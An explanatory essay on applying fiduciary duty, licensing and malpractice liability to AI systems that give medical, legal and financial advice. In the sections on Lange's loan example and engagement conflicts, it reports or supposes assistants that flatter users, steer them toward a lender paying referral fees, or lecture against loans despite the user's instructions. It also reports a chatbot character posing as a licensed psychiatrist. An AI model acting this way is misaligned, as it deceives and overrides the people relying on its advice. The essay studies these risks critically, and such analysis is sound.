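# Should AI systems that give expert advice be held to the fiduciary standards of doctors, lawyers and financial advisers?

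## What professionals owe their clients, and what AI companies owe their users

A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act in the interest of another person who relies on them, such as a trustee looking after a child's inheritance. Lawyers and many financial advisers are fiduciaries, and courts in the United States and Canada generally treat doctors as fiduciaries too. People in these occupations must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Clients can sue them when careless advice does harm, and most need official permission to practise. AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude now answer many of the questions that people used to take to a professional, but the companies behind them mostly work without these obligations. Legislators, judges and scholars disagree about whether that should change.

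Clients need protection because they know so much less than the people they consult. Patients, for example, often cannot tell whether a diagnosis was sound, even afterwards. The legal scholar Haupt (2019) argued in *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* that lawmakers who worry about advice from software should start with the rules for human professionals and check how well each one carries over. This approach makes sense because the rules serve different purposes, and some carry over much better than others.

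### The parts of fiduciary duty

Fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act in another person's interest. It arises when someone undertakes to act for a person who relies on them. Haupt divides it into loyalty and care. Lawyers often add candour and confidentiality, which some courts treat as parts of loyalty and others as separate duties.

The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to profit at the client's expense and requires the adviser to remove or disclose conflicts of interest. A financial adviser who earns a commission on a fund may not steer a client into it without disclosing the commission. The duty of care requires reasonable skill and attention, so a doctor checks a patient's allergies before writing a prescription. Candour means telling clients what they need to know even when it is awkward, so a lawyer who has missed a filing deadline must tell the client, who may then sue. Confidentiality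 forbids a doctor to tell a patient's employer that the patient is being treated for depression.

An adviser can satisfy one of these duties and break another. A very competent financial adviser might choose between two funds that hold the same shares and put the client into the more expensive one because it pays a commission. The investment is sound, but the client loses money because of the adviser's conflict of interest. A new lawyer who handles a friend's case for free and works on it every weekend is loyal, but still fails in the duty of care by filing it a day too late.

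Courts treat the two failures differently as well. A negligence claim fails if nobody suffered harm, whereas a disloyal fiduciary may have to hand over a profit even when the client lost nothing. In the 1966 English case *Boardman v Phipps*, a family trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries used information they had gained while acting for the trust to buy shares in a company the trust had invested in. They acted honestly, and the trust made money from their efforts. The House of Lords still made them give up their profit, less an allowance for their work, because they had not obtained informed consent.

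Professionals can also owe a duty of care without being fiduciaries. Australian patients can sue a careless surgeon, even though the country's High Court declined in 1996 to treat the ordinary doctor-patient relationship as fiduciary, partly because contract and negligence law already gave patients remedies.

### Malpractice and the standard of care

Malpractice is negligence by a professional that injures a client or patient. The person suing has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. For example, a doctor could breach the duty to a patient by prescribing amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, after the patient has said she is allergic to penicillin.

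- **Duty:** the doctor had taken her on as a patient. Someone who overhears medical gossip at a party has usually taken on no such duty.
- **Breach:** the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of skill against which a court measures what a professional did.
- **Causation:** the amoxicillin brought on her reaction, and she would not have had it anyway.
- **Damage:** she suffered a real injury. If she spots the mistake at the pharmacy and never takes the pills, she has no claim, however bad the prescription was.

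Causation is often the hardest part of a malpractice claim to prove. A client whose lawyer missed a deadline must usually show that she would have won the original case, so she has to argue that case as part of the malpractice suit. Someone who took advice from a chatbot has trouble even showing that the company owed them a duty, because malpractice claims require a professional relationship and chatbot companies commonly deny in their terms of use that one exists.

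The standard of care usually comes from the profession itself. In ordinary negligence cases, a court can decide that a whole industry has been careless. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of their competitors did not either. Judges defer more to the professions. They ask, as Haupt puts it, whether the professional fell below the standard that custom dictates, and other members of the profession testify about what that custom is. Some US states ask instead what a reasonable doctor would have done, with custom as strong evidence. Courts once compared a doctor with others in the same locality but later moved to a national standard.

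A standard based on custom makes it legally risky to depart from normal practice, even when the new method is better. It is also hard to apply to software. A court could compare a chatbot's medical answer with what doctors customarily advise or with what other chatbots produce, and the two comparisons could lead to opposite verdicts. Haupt also asked what happens to the standard once software diagnoses better than doctors do. A company could then meet the human standard with a product much worse than its competitors'.

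### Licences, and how the three professions compare

Licensure is the rule that only people approved by the government may practise a profession. In the United States, the individual states grant most licences. A doctor must earn a medical degree, complete a period of supervised hospital training and pass a series of national exams. A lawyer usually must earn a law degree, pass the bar exam and have a clean enough record to satisfy a character review. A board or court can later reprimand, suspend or strike off the professional for incompetence, dishonesty or certain crimes, without waiting for an injured client to sue.

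People who do work reserved for licensed professionals without a licence commit unauthorised practice. Athni (2026) explains in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* that Pennsylvania's medical practice law also covers people who falsely present themselves as licensed, and that the state can ask a court to stop them even if no patient has been harmed. A malpractice claim, by contrast, requires an injury.

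Finance is the least uniform of the three sectors. Registered investment advisers, who charge for advice about securities, are fiduciaries. Brokers, who buy and sell securities for customers and often recommend them, come under a different federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020. The table outlines the US position. The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, and FINRA is the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

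| | Permission to practise | Loyalty | Consequences of careless advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | State licence | Courts generally treat them as fiduciaries; federal law also restricts kickbacks | Malpractice suit; the state medical board can suspend or revoke the licence |
| Lawyers | Admission to a state bar | Fiduciaries, with detailed conflict rules; clients cannot waive some conflicts | Malpractice suit; suspension or disbarment |
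| Registered investment advisers | Registration with the SEC or a state | Fiduciaries throughout the advisory relationship | Civil claim or arbitration; regulators can fine or bar them |
| Brokers | Registration with the SEC and membership of FINRA | Must not put their own interest ahead of a retail customer's when recommending; generally no duty to monitor the account afterwards | Usually arbitration; FINRA or the SEC can fine or bar them |

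Holding AI systems to the standard of financial advisers is complicated because there is no single standard. A broker may owe customers weaker duties than an investment adviser does, and many customers do not know which of the two they have.

### Who could carry the duty when software gives the advice

An AI system is not a legal person. It cannot own money, sign a contract or appear in court as a defendant, so any duty has to fall on a person or an organisation. That could be the developer, which trains the AI model, or the deployer, which offers the system to users and may also be the developer. In some settings, it could also be a supervising professional who uses the system's output and is responsible for it.

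OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a family doctor in Miles City, Montana, who drafts her notes of patient visits with Oracle Clinical Assist, a product that relies on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the developer, Oracle is the deployer, and the doctor remains responsible for her patients. If one of those patients asks ChatGPT about the same symptoms at home, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and no licensed doctor checks the answer before the patient reads it.

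Ordinary users can complicate the chain further. On Character.AI, where people create their own chatbot characters, one character presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. Pennsylvania sued in May 2026, and Athni notes that it named only the company, not the user who had made the character.

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, has argued that the main thing AI lacks as an adviser is the ability to suffer consequences. According to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, Lo thinks AI already has the financial knowledge to replace human advisers, but that putting clients first has "no teeth" without personal liability. A human adviser who betrays a client risks regulatory sanctions, a civil suit and possibly prosecution. Haupt similarly points out that the threat of suspension may make a doctor more careful but is unlikely to affect a machine-learning system.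 Both are right about the software, but penalties could still influence the company behind it, which can lose money or permission to sell a product and can retrain or withdraw a model to avoid that. How strongly companies respond is an empirical question.

In 2019, Haupt proposed placing the obligations on the human professional who uses the system. She thought licensing these professionals would be enough for the time being, because AI seldom gave advice on its own, but that the system itself should need a licence once it began to do so. Very many people now consult AI without a professional.

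### How many people ask AI for advice

The best figures on AI use are for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that the share who use AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026.

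OpenAI reports, from its own message data, that more than 40 million people a day bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users does so in a given week. It also reports survey results showing that three in five US adults had used AI for health in the previous three months, but this claim deserves more caution. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives 32% over a whole year. The two polls may have worded the question differently (OpenAI's covers "AI tools", KFF's chatbots), but the gap is large and the lower figure fits the other independent polls.

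For law, the most useful study is British. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the law-reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 16.3% had asked a chatbot about it, including 26% of those aged 18 to 24. The true national figure may be lower, because participants were recruited through Prolific, an online panel that probably favours people comfortable with new software. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on AI alone, and some used it to check up on their own solicitors.

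Financial use looks smaller, though the estimate depends on the question asked. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, a Gallup study with the investment firm Edward Jones, reports that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it. That is roughly one in seven of all adults, since about three-quarters had sought guidance. The poll surveyed 5,075 people aged 21 and over in March and April 2026, according to The Commercial Record (2026). Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) gives a higher figure of 25%, but it includes people who only researched a topic. Only 5% had made a specific investment based on what they learned from AI.

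All of these figures include both people reading up on something and people asking what to do. The difference matters legally because professional duties attach much more readily to advice for a particular person than to general information. Having a chatbot explain a lab report is closer to using an encyclopaedia than to seeing a doctor. Anthropic tried to separate the two by running a classifier on about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026, each from a different user, to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. There were about 38,000, or 6%, which is still a great deal of advice given the enormous number of conversations. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these and personal finance for 11%, according to an article from the University of Michigan.

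Many people who ask AI for advice have limited access to a professional. KFF found that 19% of those who use AI for health information cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited not having a regular provider. Kemp reports that in the Gallup study, 60% of financially comfortable Americans who sought guidance had worked with a professional adviser, compared with 14% of those under financial stress, who were somewhat more likely to use AI. For some people, then, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine or a relative, and a rule that improved AI advice but made it much scarcer could leave them worse off.

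### Three questions in place of one

Holding AI to professional standards could mean imposing any of three obligations: a fiduciary duty of loyalty, a licensing requirement, or liability for harm. Existing law does not always impose them together. A family friend who acts as a trustee owes strict loyalty and is liable for careless management, but needs no licence. American hairdressers need a licence and are liable if they carelessly cause a chemical burn, but they are not fiduciaries. A toaster manufacturer is neither licensed nor a fiduciary, but is liable when a defective toaster burns someone.

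The first question is therefore whether the company should owe its users loyalty. A duty of loyalty concerns the company's financial interests and motives more than the accuracy of its advice. If a company deploying an AI system takes payments from a fund manager, the duty would forbid it to secretly tilt its answers about pensions towards that manager's funds, but would do little about honest mistakes in the arithmetic.

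Whether the company should pay for careless advice is a separate question. The answer depends largely on deterrence, the effect of expected liability on how carefully people or companies act. It also depends on compensation, because users now usually bear the losses from a wrong dose or a missed deadline. If the prospect of being sued does not make advice more careful, or makes companies refuse to answer useful questions, the case for liability has to rest on compensation alone.

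Finally, a licensing rule would require an authority to approve a system before the public could use it, and would let that authority withdraw approval later. This could stop bad advice before anyone acted on it, but it would also delay or block good advice. Whether to require a licence therefore depends on how well the approval process can tell good advice from bad, and on what people would do for advice in the meantime.

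## The legal and ethical argument over making AI companies fiduciaries

The proposal to make technology companies fiduciaries began as an argument about privacy. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, sketched it in a blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), and developed it in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He had companies like Facebook and Google in mind. They hold sensitive information about people who cannot see what happens to it, and they owe those people only what they promise in their terms of use.

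Balkin wanted the law to treat many online companies as "information fiduciaries", with a duty not to use people's information against their interests, whatever the contract says. He compared these companies to doctors and lawyers. Patients depend on a doctor's expertise, cannot monitor her work and tell her their secrets because she encourages them to trust her, so the law forbids her to use those secrets against them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, he argued that many online companies also invite trust and keep their operations secret, and that their users cannot check what the companies will do with their information.

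Labelling a company a fiduciary also lets lawmakers restrict what it discloses, as they can with a doctor, in ways the First Amendment's protection of free speech in the United States might otherwise prevent. The amendment may allow a stranger to publish the fact that someone has cancer, but it generally doesn't allow her doctor to. Haupt notes that professionals cannot use the First Amendment as a defence against malpractice claims over bad advice, and thinks the same rules should govern professional advice from AI.

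Balkin thought these companies' duties should fit the service each provides and the dependence it encourages, so Facebook's could be narrower than a doctor's. His proposal would forbid a company to sell a user's questions about her depression to an insurer that would raise her premiums, but would do much less to make the company's advice to her accurate.

Haupt bases her argument on the advice itself and the client's lack of expert knowledge. In *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019), she points out that a patient who reads a medical website has plenty of information but still needs someone to interpret it. When software does the interpreting, the important gap in knowledge is between the patient and the software. She concludes that if software provides a service that carries fiduciary duties offline, all of those duties should apply online too. Because these duties come from the professional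 nature of the service, her argument doesn't need Balkin's analogy.

This works well for an app that offers only therapy. It is less clear how this applies to a general assistant that answers questions about antidepressants but also helps with recipes and poems.

### Lange's argument from control, reliance and undertaking

The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, offers an argument that could cover general assistants. It concerns the relationship between user and developer, which lasts as long as the user keeps coming back. The developer has discretion over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes, and can change any of this later. Users are vulnerable to those choices because they cannot inspect the training data or the company's tests. They also come to rely on the developer as they share their history, personalise the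 assistant and build habits around it.

These features are not enough to make someone a fiduciary. As Lange acknowledges, employers have discretion over things that matter enormously to their employees, yet employment is not in itself a fiduciary relationship. Fiduciary law also requires an undertaking, which can be express or implied. Trustees give one by accepting the role. Lange thinks AI developers give one by designing assistants that seem attentive and concerned for the user, and so invite reliance. He adds that courts can recognise an undertaking even where the contract denies one, as chatbot companies' terms of use commonly do.

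Lange argues that fiduciary status has no degrees, and that every company with it owes duties of loyalty, care, candour and good faith. How much those duties require depends on what the company built the assistant for, how much personal disclosure it invites and how long it expects people to keep using it. The maker of a companion app therefore owes more candour than the maker of a spreadsheet helper. Lange sets a fairly low threshold for fiduciary status. A general-purpose assistant meets it in ordinary use if someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and told it about their life.

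The argument depends mostly on the undertaking, which is also the easiest part to dispute. According to *Advisors as Fiduciaries*, an article in the *Florida Law Review*, most legal scholars appear to agree that fiduciary relationships arise when one party has discretion over another's assets or affairs. A trustee can sell a beneficiary's house, for example, but a chatbot company usually has no such power over its users' affairs. The discretion Lange describes is over the company's own product. Carmakers have that kind of discretion too, and drivers' lives depend on it, but carmakers are not their customers' fiduciaries. However, the traditional view has trouble explaining why a registered investment adviser who only makes recommendations owes fiduciary duties, even though the client makes every decision. AI agents that can move money or sign forms for a user are closer to trustees.

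A more serious limitation is that Lange restricts the argument to extended use. A doctor owes duties from the first consultation, but Lange's account may not cover someone who asks a chatbot one question about chest pain and never returns. He also presents it as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, and does not claim that it would give an individual user grounds to sue.

Lange assigns each duty to whoever controls the activity it covers. A company that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, and a different company that monitors conversations owes care in monitoring them. He leaves open how the duties apply when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

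### The four duties applied to a loan

Suppose a woman has planned her household budget with an AI assistant for a year. She needs $10,000 for a new roof and asks which of two three-year loans she should take. Her credit union charges 9% interest and an online lender charges 14%, so the online loan would cost her about $860 more in total. The online lender pays the assistant's owner $300 for each customer the assistant sends. To keep things simple, one company both trains and runs the assistant.

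The duty of **loyalty** requires the company to use its control over the assistant in her interest and not to put its own interest first. Recommending the online loan to earn $300 is an obvious breach. Lange thinks the conflict can be a breach even if the assistant recommends the credit union, because nobody can rely on a judgement made under such a conflict. As in *Boardman v Phipps*, it makes no difference that the client lost nothing.

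Lange takes from fiduciary law a sequence of steps for dealing with conflicts of interest. The company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect the company's judgement, for example by keeping the staff who sell referrals away from training decisions, recording how it makes those decisions and letting outsiders review them. If that fails too, it must stop the conflicted activity, which here means recommending loans while taking lenders' money. Read literally, the first step requires the company to turn down referral fees, because it always can. That is stricter than the rule for many human advisers, who may keep a commission if they disclose it properly.

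Conflicts over engagement are harder to remove. Developers commonly train assistants on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to reward agreement, so an assistant may flatter users under any business model. If the company also earns more when people keep chatting, it has a reason not to correct this. Lange argues that a human adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas engagement is often part of what developers train commercial assistants to pursue. The extent of the conflict has to be established for each company, because a developer that charges a flat subscription and rewards accurate answers has a much weaker conflict than one that trains its model to maximise return visits.

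The duty of care requires the assistant to get the interest calculation right and the company to find out whether its loan advice is going wrong. For example, many users who took the recommended loans might now be asking for help with missed payments, a pattern that the company could see but no single borrower could. According to Lange, a company that could have checked for such patterns and didn't has failed in its duty of care, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. But checking requires the company to observe its users more closely, and Lange accepts that this gives it more power over them.

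**Candour.** The borrower needs to know about the $300. If the company signs the deal with the lender seven months after she started using the assistant, it must tell her then. A line in the terms she accepted at the start would not be enough. Lange argues that a sign-up warning about an assistant's tendency to flatter also does little good, because users forget it or assume the current conversation is an exception. The assistant must also be honest in the conversation itself.

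**Good faith.** Now suppose the company turns down the lender's money, but its staff think people borrow too much. They update the assistant to argue against every loan, overriding the woman's instruction to compare interest rates without lecturing her. The company has no financial conflict and has disclosed the change, but Lange still sees a breach because the woman never authorised the company to impose its own view of how she should live. Good faith limits the reasons a company may have for changing an assistant people already depend on, but it allows changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse.

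The lender might also be liable. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, argues on his training company's website, TeachPrivacy, that third parties who induce a fiduciary to break its duty have received too little attention. In the 1965 case *Hammonds v. Aetna*, a federal court in Ohio held that an insurer could be liable for inducing a doctor to breach a patient's confidence. If the companies that own AI assistants became fiduciaries, a lender who knowingly paid them for biased recommendations could face a similar claim.

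### Erickson's argument from human-like design

Jacob Erickson, of Vassar College, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), he argues that companies acquire responsibilities when they design a conversational agent to behave like a human adviser, because an assistant that seems to understand people and care about them leads them to trust it as they would a person. Since an assistant can seem human from its opening sentence, Erickson's argument could cover someone's first conversation with it, which Lange's may not.

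But it would be odd for the whole duty to depend on appearance, since a curt financial adviser owes the same loyalty as a charming one. If human-like design created the duty, a company could weaken its obligations by giving the loan assistant a duller personality, even if it kept recommending the same expensive loan. It seems better to treat warmth and apparent concern as evidence that the company has invited reliance, alongside other evidence such as advertising the product as a financial adviser.

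Erickson is also more accepting of disclosure. In his example, a user asks for advice about small-business loans on a platform that has received money from payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. He says the platform would have to disclose the funding, perhaps at the top of the message. In general, he would let a company disclose a conflict, eliminate it or refuse to answer. Under that rule, the owner of the loan assistant might keep its $300 and add a notice. The notice would protect borrowers only if they saw it and discounted the advice. Researchers have begun to test whether people do this in experiments with advertising in chatbots.

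### Duties to users and duties to shareholders

The best-known attack on Balkin's proposal is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen. They argued that directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders under the law of Delaware, where such companies are usually incorporated. Addictive and inflammatory content raises the company's profits but harms its users, so a duty to users would seem to give the directors conflicting obligations.

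Khan and Pozen considered four ways to resolve the conflict between a company's duties to its users and to its shareholders. Directors could put users first, but Khan and Pozen thought Delaware law did not allow it. Serving users well might make shareholders richer in the long run, but if so, Facebook would presumably have done it already. Legislators could change corporate law, though Balkin had not asked them to. The last option was to weaken the duty to users until it no longer threatened profits, but Khan and Pozen doubted that the weaker duty would deserve to be called fiduciary.

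Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that these critics confuse the company with its directors. Delaware law places duties on directors, while Balkin would place one on the company. Once the company owes that duty, corporate law gives its directors reason to make sure the company complies. Directors likewise cannot tell a company to dump toxic waste because it is cheaper. This split is already common in finance. BlackRock, a Delaware corporation that managed $8.68 trillion for customers at the end of 2020, owes fiduciary duties to those customers, while its directors owe duties to its shareholders.

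Tuch's legal argument is more persuasive, so corporate law need not stop legislators from imposing a fiduciary duty on AI companies. Khan and Pozen's worry about business models is harder to dismiss. They doubted that a company whose revenue depends on working against its users could be a fiduciary without changing fundamentally. Tuch answers that fiduciary rules exist because of self-interest, and that a strict duty might cut off some sources of income, perhaps for the better. In the loan example, the company would lose its referral fees because the rule is meant to remove them.

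Khan and Pozen also feared that a fiduciary label would make legislators complacent and replace stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies. Tuch wants only to keep information fiduciaries as an option, and does not try to settle whether they are better than the alternatives. Legislators had already drafted privacy bills along these lines when he wrote.

There is also some doubt about how much fiduciary law achieves in the professions used as the model. Halabi (2020), in *Against Fiduciary Utopianism*, criticises the spread of fiduciary proposals by examining doctors and patients, where people commonly assume that courts enforce these duties effectively. Doctors also face specific statutes, such as the federal restrictions on kickbacks, so their good behaviour is weak evidence that a general duty of loyalty works on its own. Financial advice offers better evidence because researchers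 have measured what changes when fiduciary rules apply.

### Tools, and assistants with no particular role

Some critics say that an AI model is a tool, and a tool cannot be loyal. Erickson replies that the duty would fall on the companies behind the system, as any legal duty must. This answers the objection, because loyalty in law depends on the adviser's conduct and conflicts of interest, not on feelings. A bank, for example, can be a trustee.

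The role of a general-purpose assistant is harder to define. A lawyer's duties follow from her agreement to handle a divorce, but the company behind a chatbot has agreed to nothing so definite and often says so. Haupt quotes a disclaimer that described Dr. A.I., a symptom-checking program for Amazon's Alexa, as an informational tool and "not a doctor". She doubts that the disclaimer determines how people use the program. A website may list several possible illnesses, but someone listening to a spoken answer may assume the first one is correct.

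Lange would look at the whole relationship and ask whether months of use have created enough reliance. An alternative is to look at each conversation separately. If a user describes her own finances and asks which loan to take, she is asking for advice, and the company could owe her an adviser's duties for that exchange without owing them to someone who wants a definition of compound interest. Companies can draw this distinction at least roughly, as Anthropic did with its classifier. Some cases would be hard to classify. For example, "Are payday loans a bad idea?" is a general question, but the person asking may be about to take one out. Lawyers already face the same difficulty in separating legal information from legal advice.

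If a fiduciary duty applied only to personal advice, a company might avoid it by making its assistant refuse personal questions. This would mainly hurt people who cannot afford a professional.

### Paternalism and conflicts between users

A duty to serve people's best interests could give companies an excuse to overrule them. Erickson discusses a user who wants tips on the best vape. A company acting as a strict guardian of her health might refuse, but he thinks the assistant should be free to answer and warn her of the risks, and should refuse only in egregious cases. To identify those cases, he suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or gradual, and whether it would fall on other people. These considerations are sensible but do not settle a case by themselves, and the company would still be the one applying them.

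Lange's duty of good faith offers some protection, because it makes the user's authorisation matter even when the company is right about her welfare. However, it applies only to later changes to the system, so it protects people's expectations more than their freedom to decide. Lange gives developers wide latitude in the original design, on the grounds that users sign up for the system as it is. An assistant that began lecturing borrowers after an update might therefore breach good faith, but one that had lectured them from its first day would not.

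Human professions handle the problem by separating advice from decisions. A doctor may tell a patient that refusing surgery is a terrible mistake, but a competent adult can still refuse it. A lawyer must generally accept her client's decision about whether to settle. A similar approach could work for AI. The assistant would give its honest opinion of the 14% loan, then help the woman apply for it if she still wanted it. This works less well for users who are in crisis or not thinking clearly, and the professions have special rules for such people too.

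Users' interests also conflict with each other, a problem Lange leaves for later work. A landlord and a tenant may ask the same assistant how to win their dispute. A law firm could not normally represent them both, but an AI company may advise both sides of thousands of disputes a day without knowing it. Tuch notes that large financial firms often owe duties to clients with competing interests. Such firms commonly use information barriers, which stop staff who work for one client from seeing another's secrets. An assistant could similarly keep conversations separate and try to give each side the best advice available.

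An AI company has to choose one design for everybody, so its users' interests can conflict even though their conversations are separate. Making the model more cautious about drug doses may protect a suicidal teenager but frustrate a nurse who needs the number quickly. The closest human comparison is probably a pension trustee, who has to treat young and retired workers fairly although an investment that suits one group may not suit the other. Trust law deals with this through a duty of impartiality. A company under such a duty would have to weigh its users' interests against each other honestly, which is a more modest obligation than the undivided loyalty people expect from their own lawyer.

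### Turning the duty into a design method

Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), tried to turn the legal duty into a procedure for designers and auditors. The designer works out the context in which people will use the system, identifies its principals (the people it should serve) and assesses their best interests. She then makes the system loyal to those interests and as careful as the context requires. For the loan assistant, the context is consumer credit and the principal is the borrower. It helps for the company to decide whom the assistant serves before it negotiates with lenders.

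The difficult step is assessing best interests. At 9%, the woman's $10,000 loan would cost her about $318 a month over three years, with $1,450 in total interest. Over five years, it would cost about $208 a month but roughly $1,000 more in interest. Which is better for her depends on how secure her job is and how she feels about debt, so a good human adviser would ask about both. The procedure requires the designer to find out what people's interests are, but it cannot provide a formula for turning such answers into a recommendation.

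Nobody can list in advance what an AI assistant should do in every situation, just as no contract covers every eventuality. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), John Nay therefore suggested giving the model the fiduciary standard itself and relying on what it has learned about how courts apply it. To test whether models understood the standard, he built thousands of test items from US court opinions. OpenAI's newest model at the time was right on 78% of them, the release before it on 73%, and a model from 2020 on only 27%, which was worse than guessing. He also proposed using legal judgements of this kind as feedback in training.

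Today's much stronger models would presumably score higher. But a high score would show only that a model can recognise disloyalty in a description of someone else's conduct. The model might still give disloyal advice if its training had rewarded such advice. Court opinions also give a skewed picture of fiduciary duty, because they come from disputes that someone thought worth the expense of a lawsuit. Few people would sue over a slightly worse loan, even though an assistant could recommend one to a million borrowers.

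Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose a further method for AI that interprets brain signals, where users are even less likely to notice manipulation. They would build loyalty, care and confidentiality into the system through a "guardian model", supported by legislation and outside oversight. Outside oversight matters for ordinary assistants too, because people at the company decide which behaviour to reward in training and whose money to accept before the assistant answers anyone. To find out whether the lender's $300 had influenced the recommendation, an auditor would need the company's records of those decisions as well as the assistant's answers.

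## How liability is supposed to deter careless advice, and what changes when the adviser is software

A duty of loyalty would stop an AI company from selling its recommendations to lenders, but it would do little about advice that is merely careless. The law deals with carelessness mainly by making the careless party pay damages. Economists have worked out in some detail when the prospect of paying makes people more careful. Most of their reasoning also applies to AI companies, though deterrence works better for software in some respects and worse in others.

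### The Hand formula

The best-known test of carelessness comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944, a tugboat crew moving barges in New York harbour accidentally set loose the barge *Anna C*, which drifted and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame for leaving nobody aboard. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the resulting loss, L. Hand thought the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

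Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose a clinic has a 2% chance each year of prescribing two drugs that interact badly, causing a loss of $200,000. The expected loss is $4,000 a year. Software that halves the risk saves $2,000 a year on average, so the clinic is negligent if it goes without the software when it costs $1,000 a year, but not when it costs $3,000. Courts rarely have numbers this precise, and juries mostly go by what seems reasonable to them. The formula is still a useful guide to what negligence law would require if courts made no mistakes.

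### Negligence compared with strict liability

Under negligence, people who cause harm pay only if they took too little care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) compares the two rules with a simple model. Someone spends x on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident that causes harm h. The best level of care minimizes the total cost to society, x + p(x)h. A strictly liable person chooses that level because she pays for both the care and the harm. Under negligence, the court sets that level as the standard. If she spends less, she owes damages for any accident, so her cheapest option is to meet the standard and owe nothing.

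In theory, negligence and strict liability produce the same amount of care. Negligence is harder to apply because the court must work out how much care was best and how much the defendant took. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was.

The rules also differ over accidents that happen despite good care, and this affects how much of an activity people do. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives the example of taxi drivers, who hit some pedestrians even when they drive carefully. Under negligence they owe nothing for those accidents, so fares don't include the cost and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares go up and people take fewer. Negligence has the same weakness with anything courts find hard to write into a standard of care, such as how much research a company should do.

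If the victims are the seller's own customers, the need for liability depends on what they know about the risk. Shavell uses food poisoning as an example. Diners who knew the risk at each restaurant would avoid the dirty kitchens, so liability would add little. But if they know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so hygiene stays poor unless restaurants are liable. Chatbot users are in much the same position, because they may know that chatbots make mistakes but can't tell which company checks its answers about drug doses.

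Negligence liability would give companies a reason to run such checks, but users who underestimated the remaining risk would still rely too much on the answers. Under strict liability, the price would include that risk, so it wouldn't matter if users misjudged it, except for harms like death that money can't compensate for.

Users can also take care, for example by asking a pharmacist before changing a dose. They would have less reason to do so if the company paid for every injury in full. The traditional solution is to deny damages to careless victims, though most US states now reduce the award instead.

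### When the threat of paying is too weak

The figures in this example are invented. An AI assistant answers questions about how to come off diazepam, a sedative that can cause seizures if people stop taking it too quickly. Each year, 2,000 users come to harm by following a bad answer, at an average cost of $5,000, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. For $2 million a year, the company could check every answer against clinical guidance, which would prevent $6 million of that harm. Under the Hand formula, the company is clearly negligent if it doesn't run the check.

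If every victim of this negligence received full compensation, skipping the check would cost the company $6 million in damages. It would owe nothing for the other $4 million in harm, which the check would not have prevented. If only one negligent injury in ten leads to payment, skipping the check costs $0.6 million in liability, so a company that cares only about money skips it. Such a company adds the check once more than a third of these injuries lead to payment, because its liability then exceeds the check's $2 million cost.

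It is plausible that few injuries from AI advice would lead to payment. Suing over a $5,000 injury can easily cost more than $5,000, and some users will never realise that the AI's answer caused their injury. Shavell points out that victims decide whether to sue by comparing their own likely award with their own costs. They have no reason to count the lawsuit's benefit to future users, even if it is much larger. Researchers have reviewed medical records to study how often injured patients make claims.

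One remedy is to raise the damages. If one injury in ten leads to payment, awards ten times as large would bring the expected payment back to $6 million. Shavell warns, though, that high awards can make people too cautious when courts sometimes find careful defendants negligent by mistake.

Insurance can also weaken deterrence. If the premium is the same with or without the check, the company saves nothing by running it. An insurer can restore the incentive if it can see whether the check is in place and sets the premium accordingly. Frakes and Jena (2015) report in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* that American malpractice insurers typically don't adjust a doctor's premium to her own record of claims. They add that doctors still have reasons to fear a lawsuit, because no policy covers the distress or the damage to their reputation.

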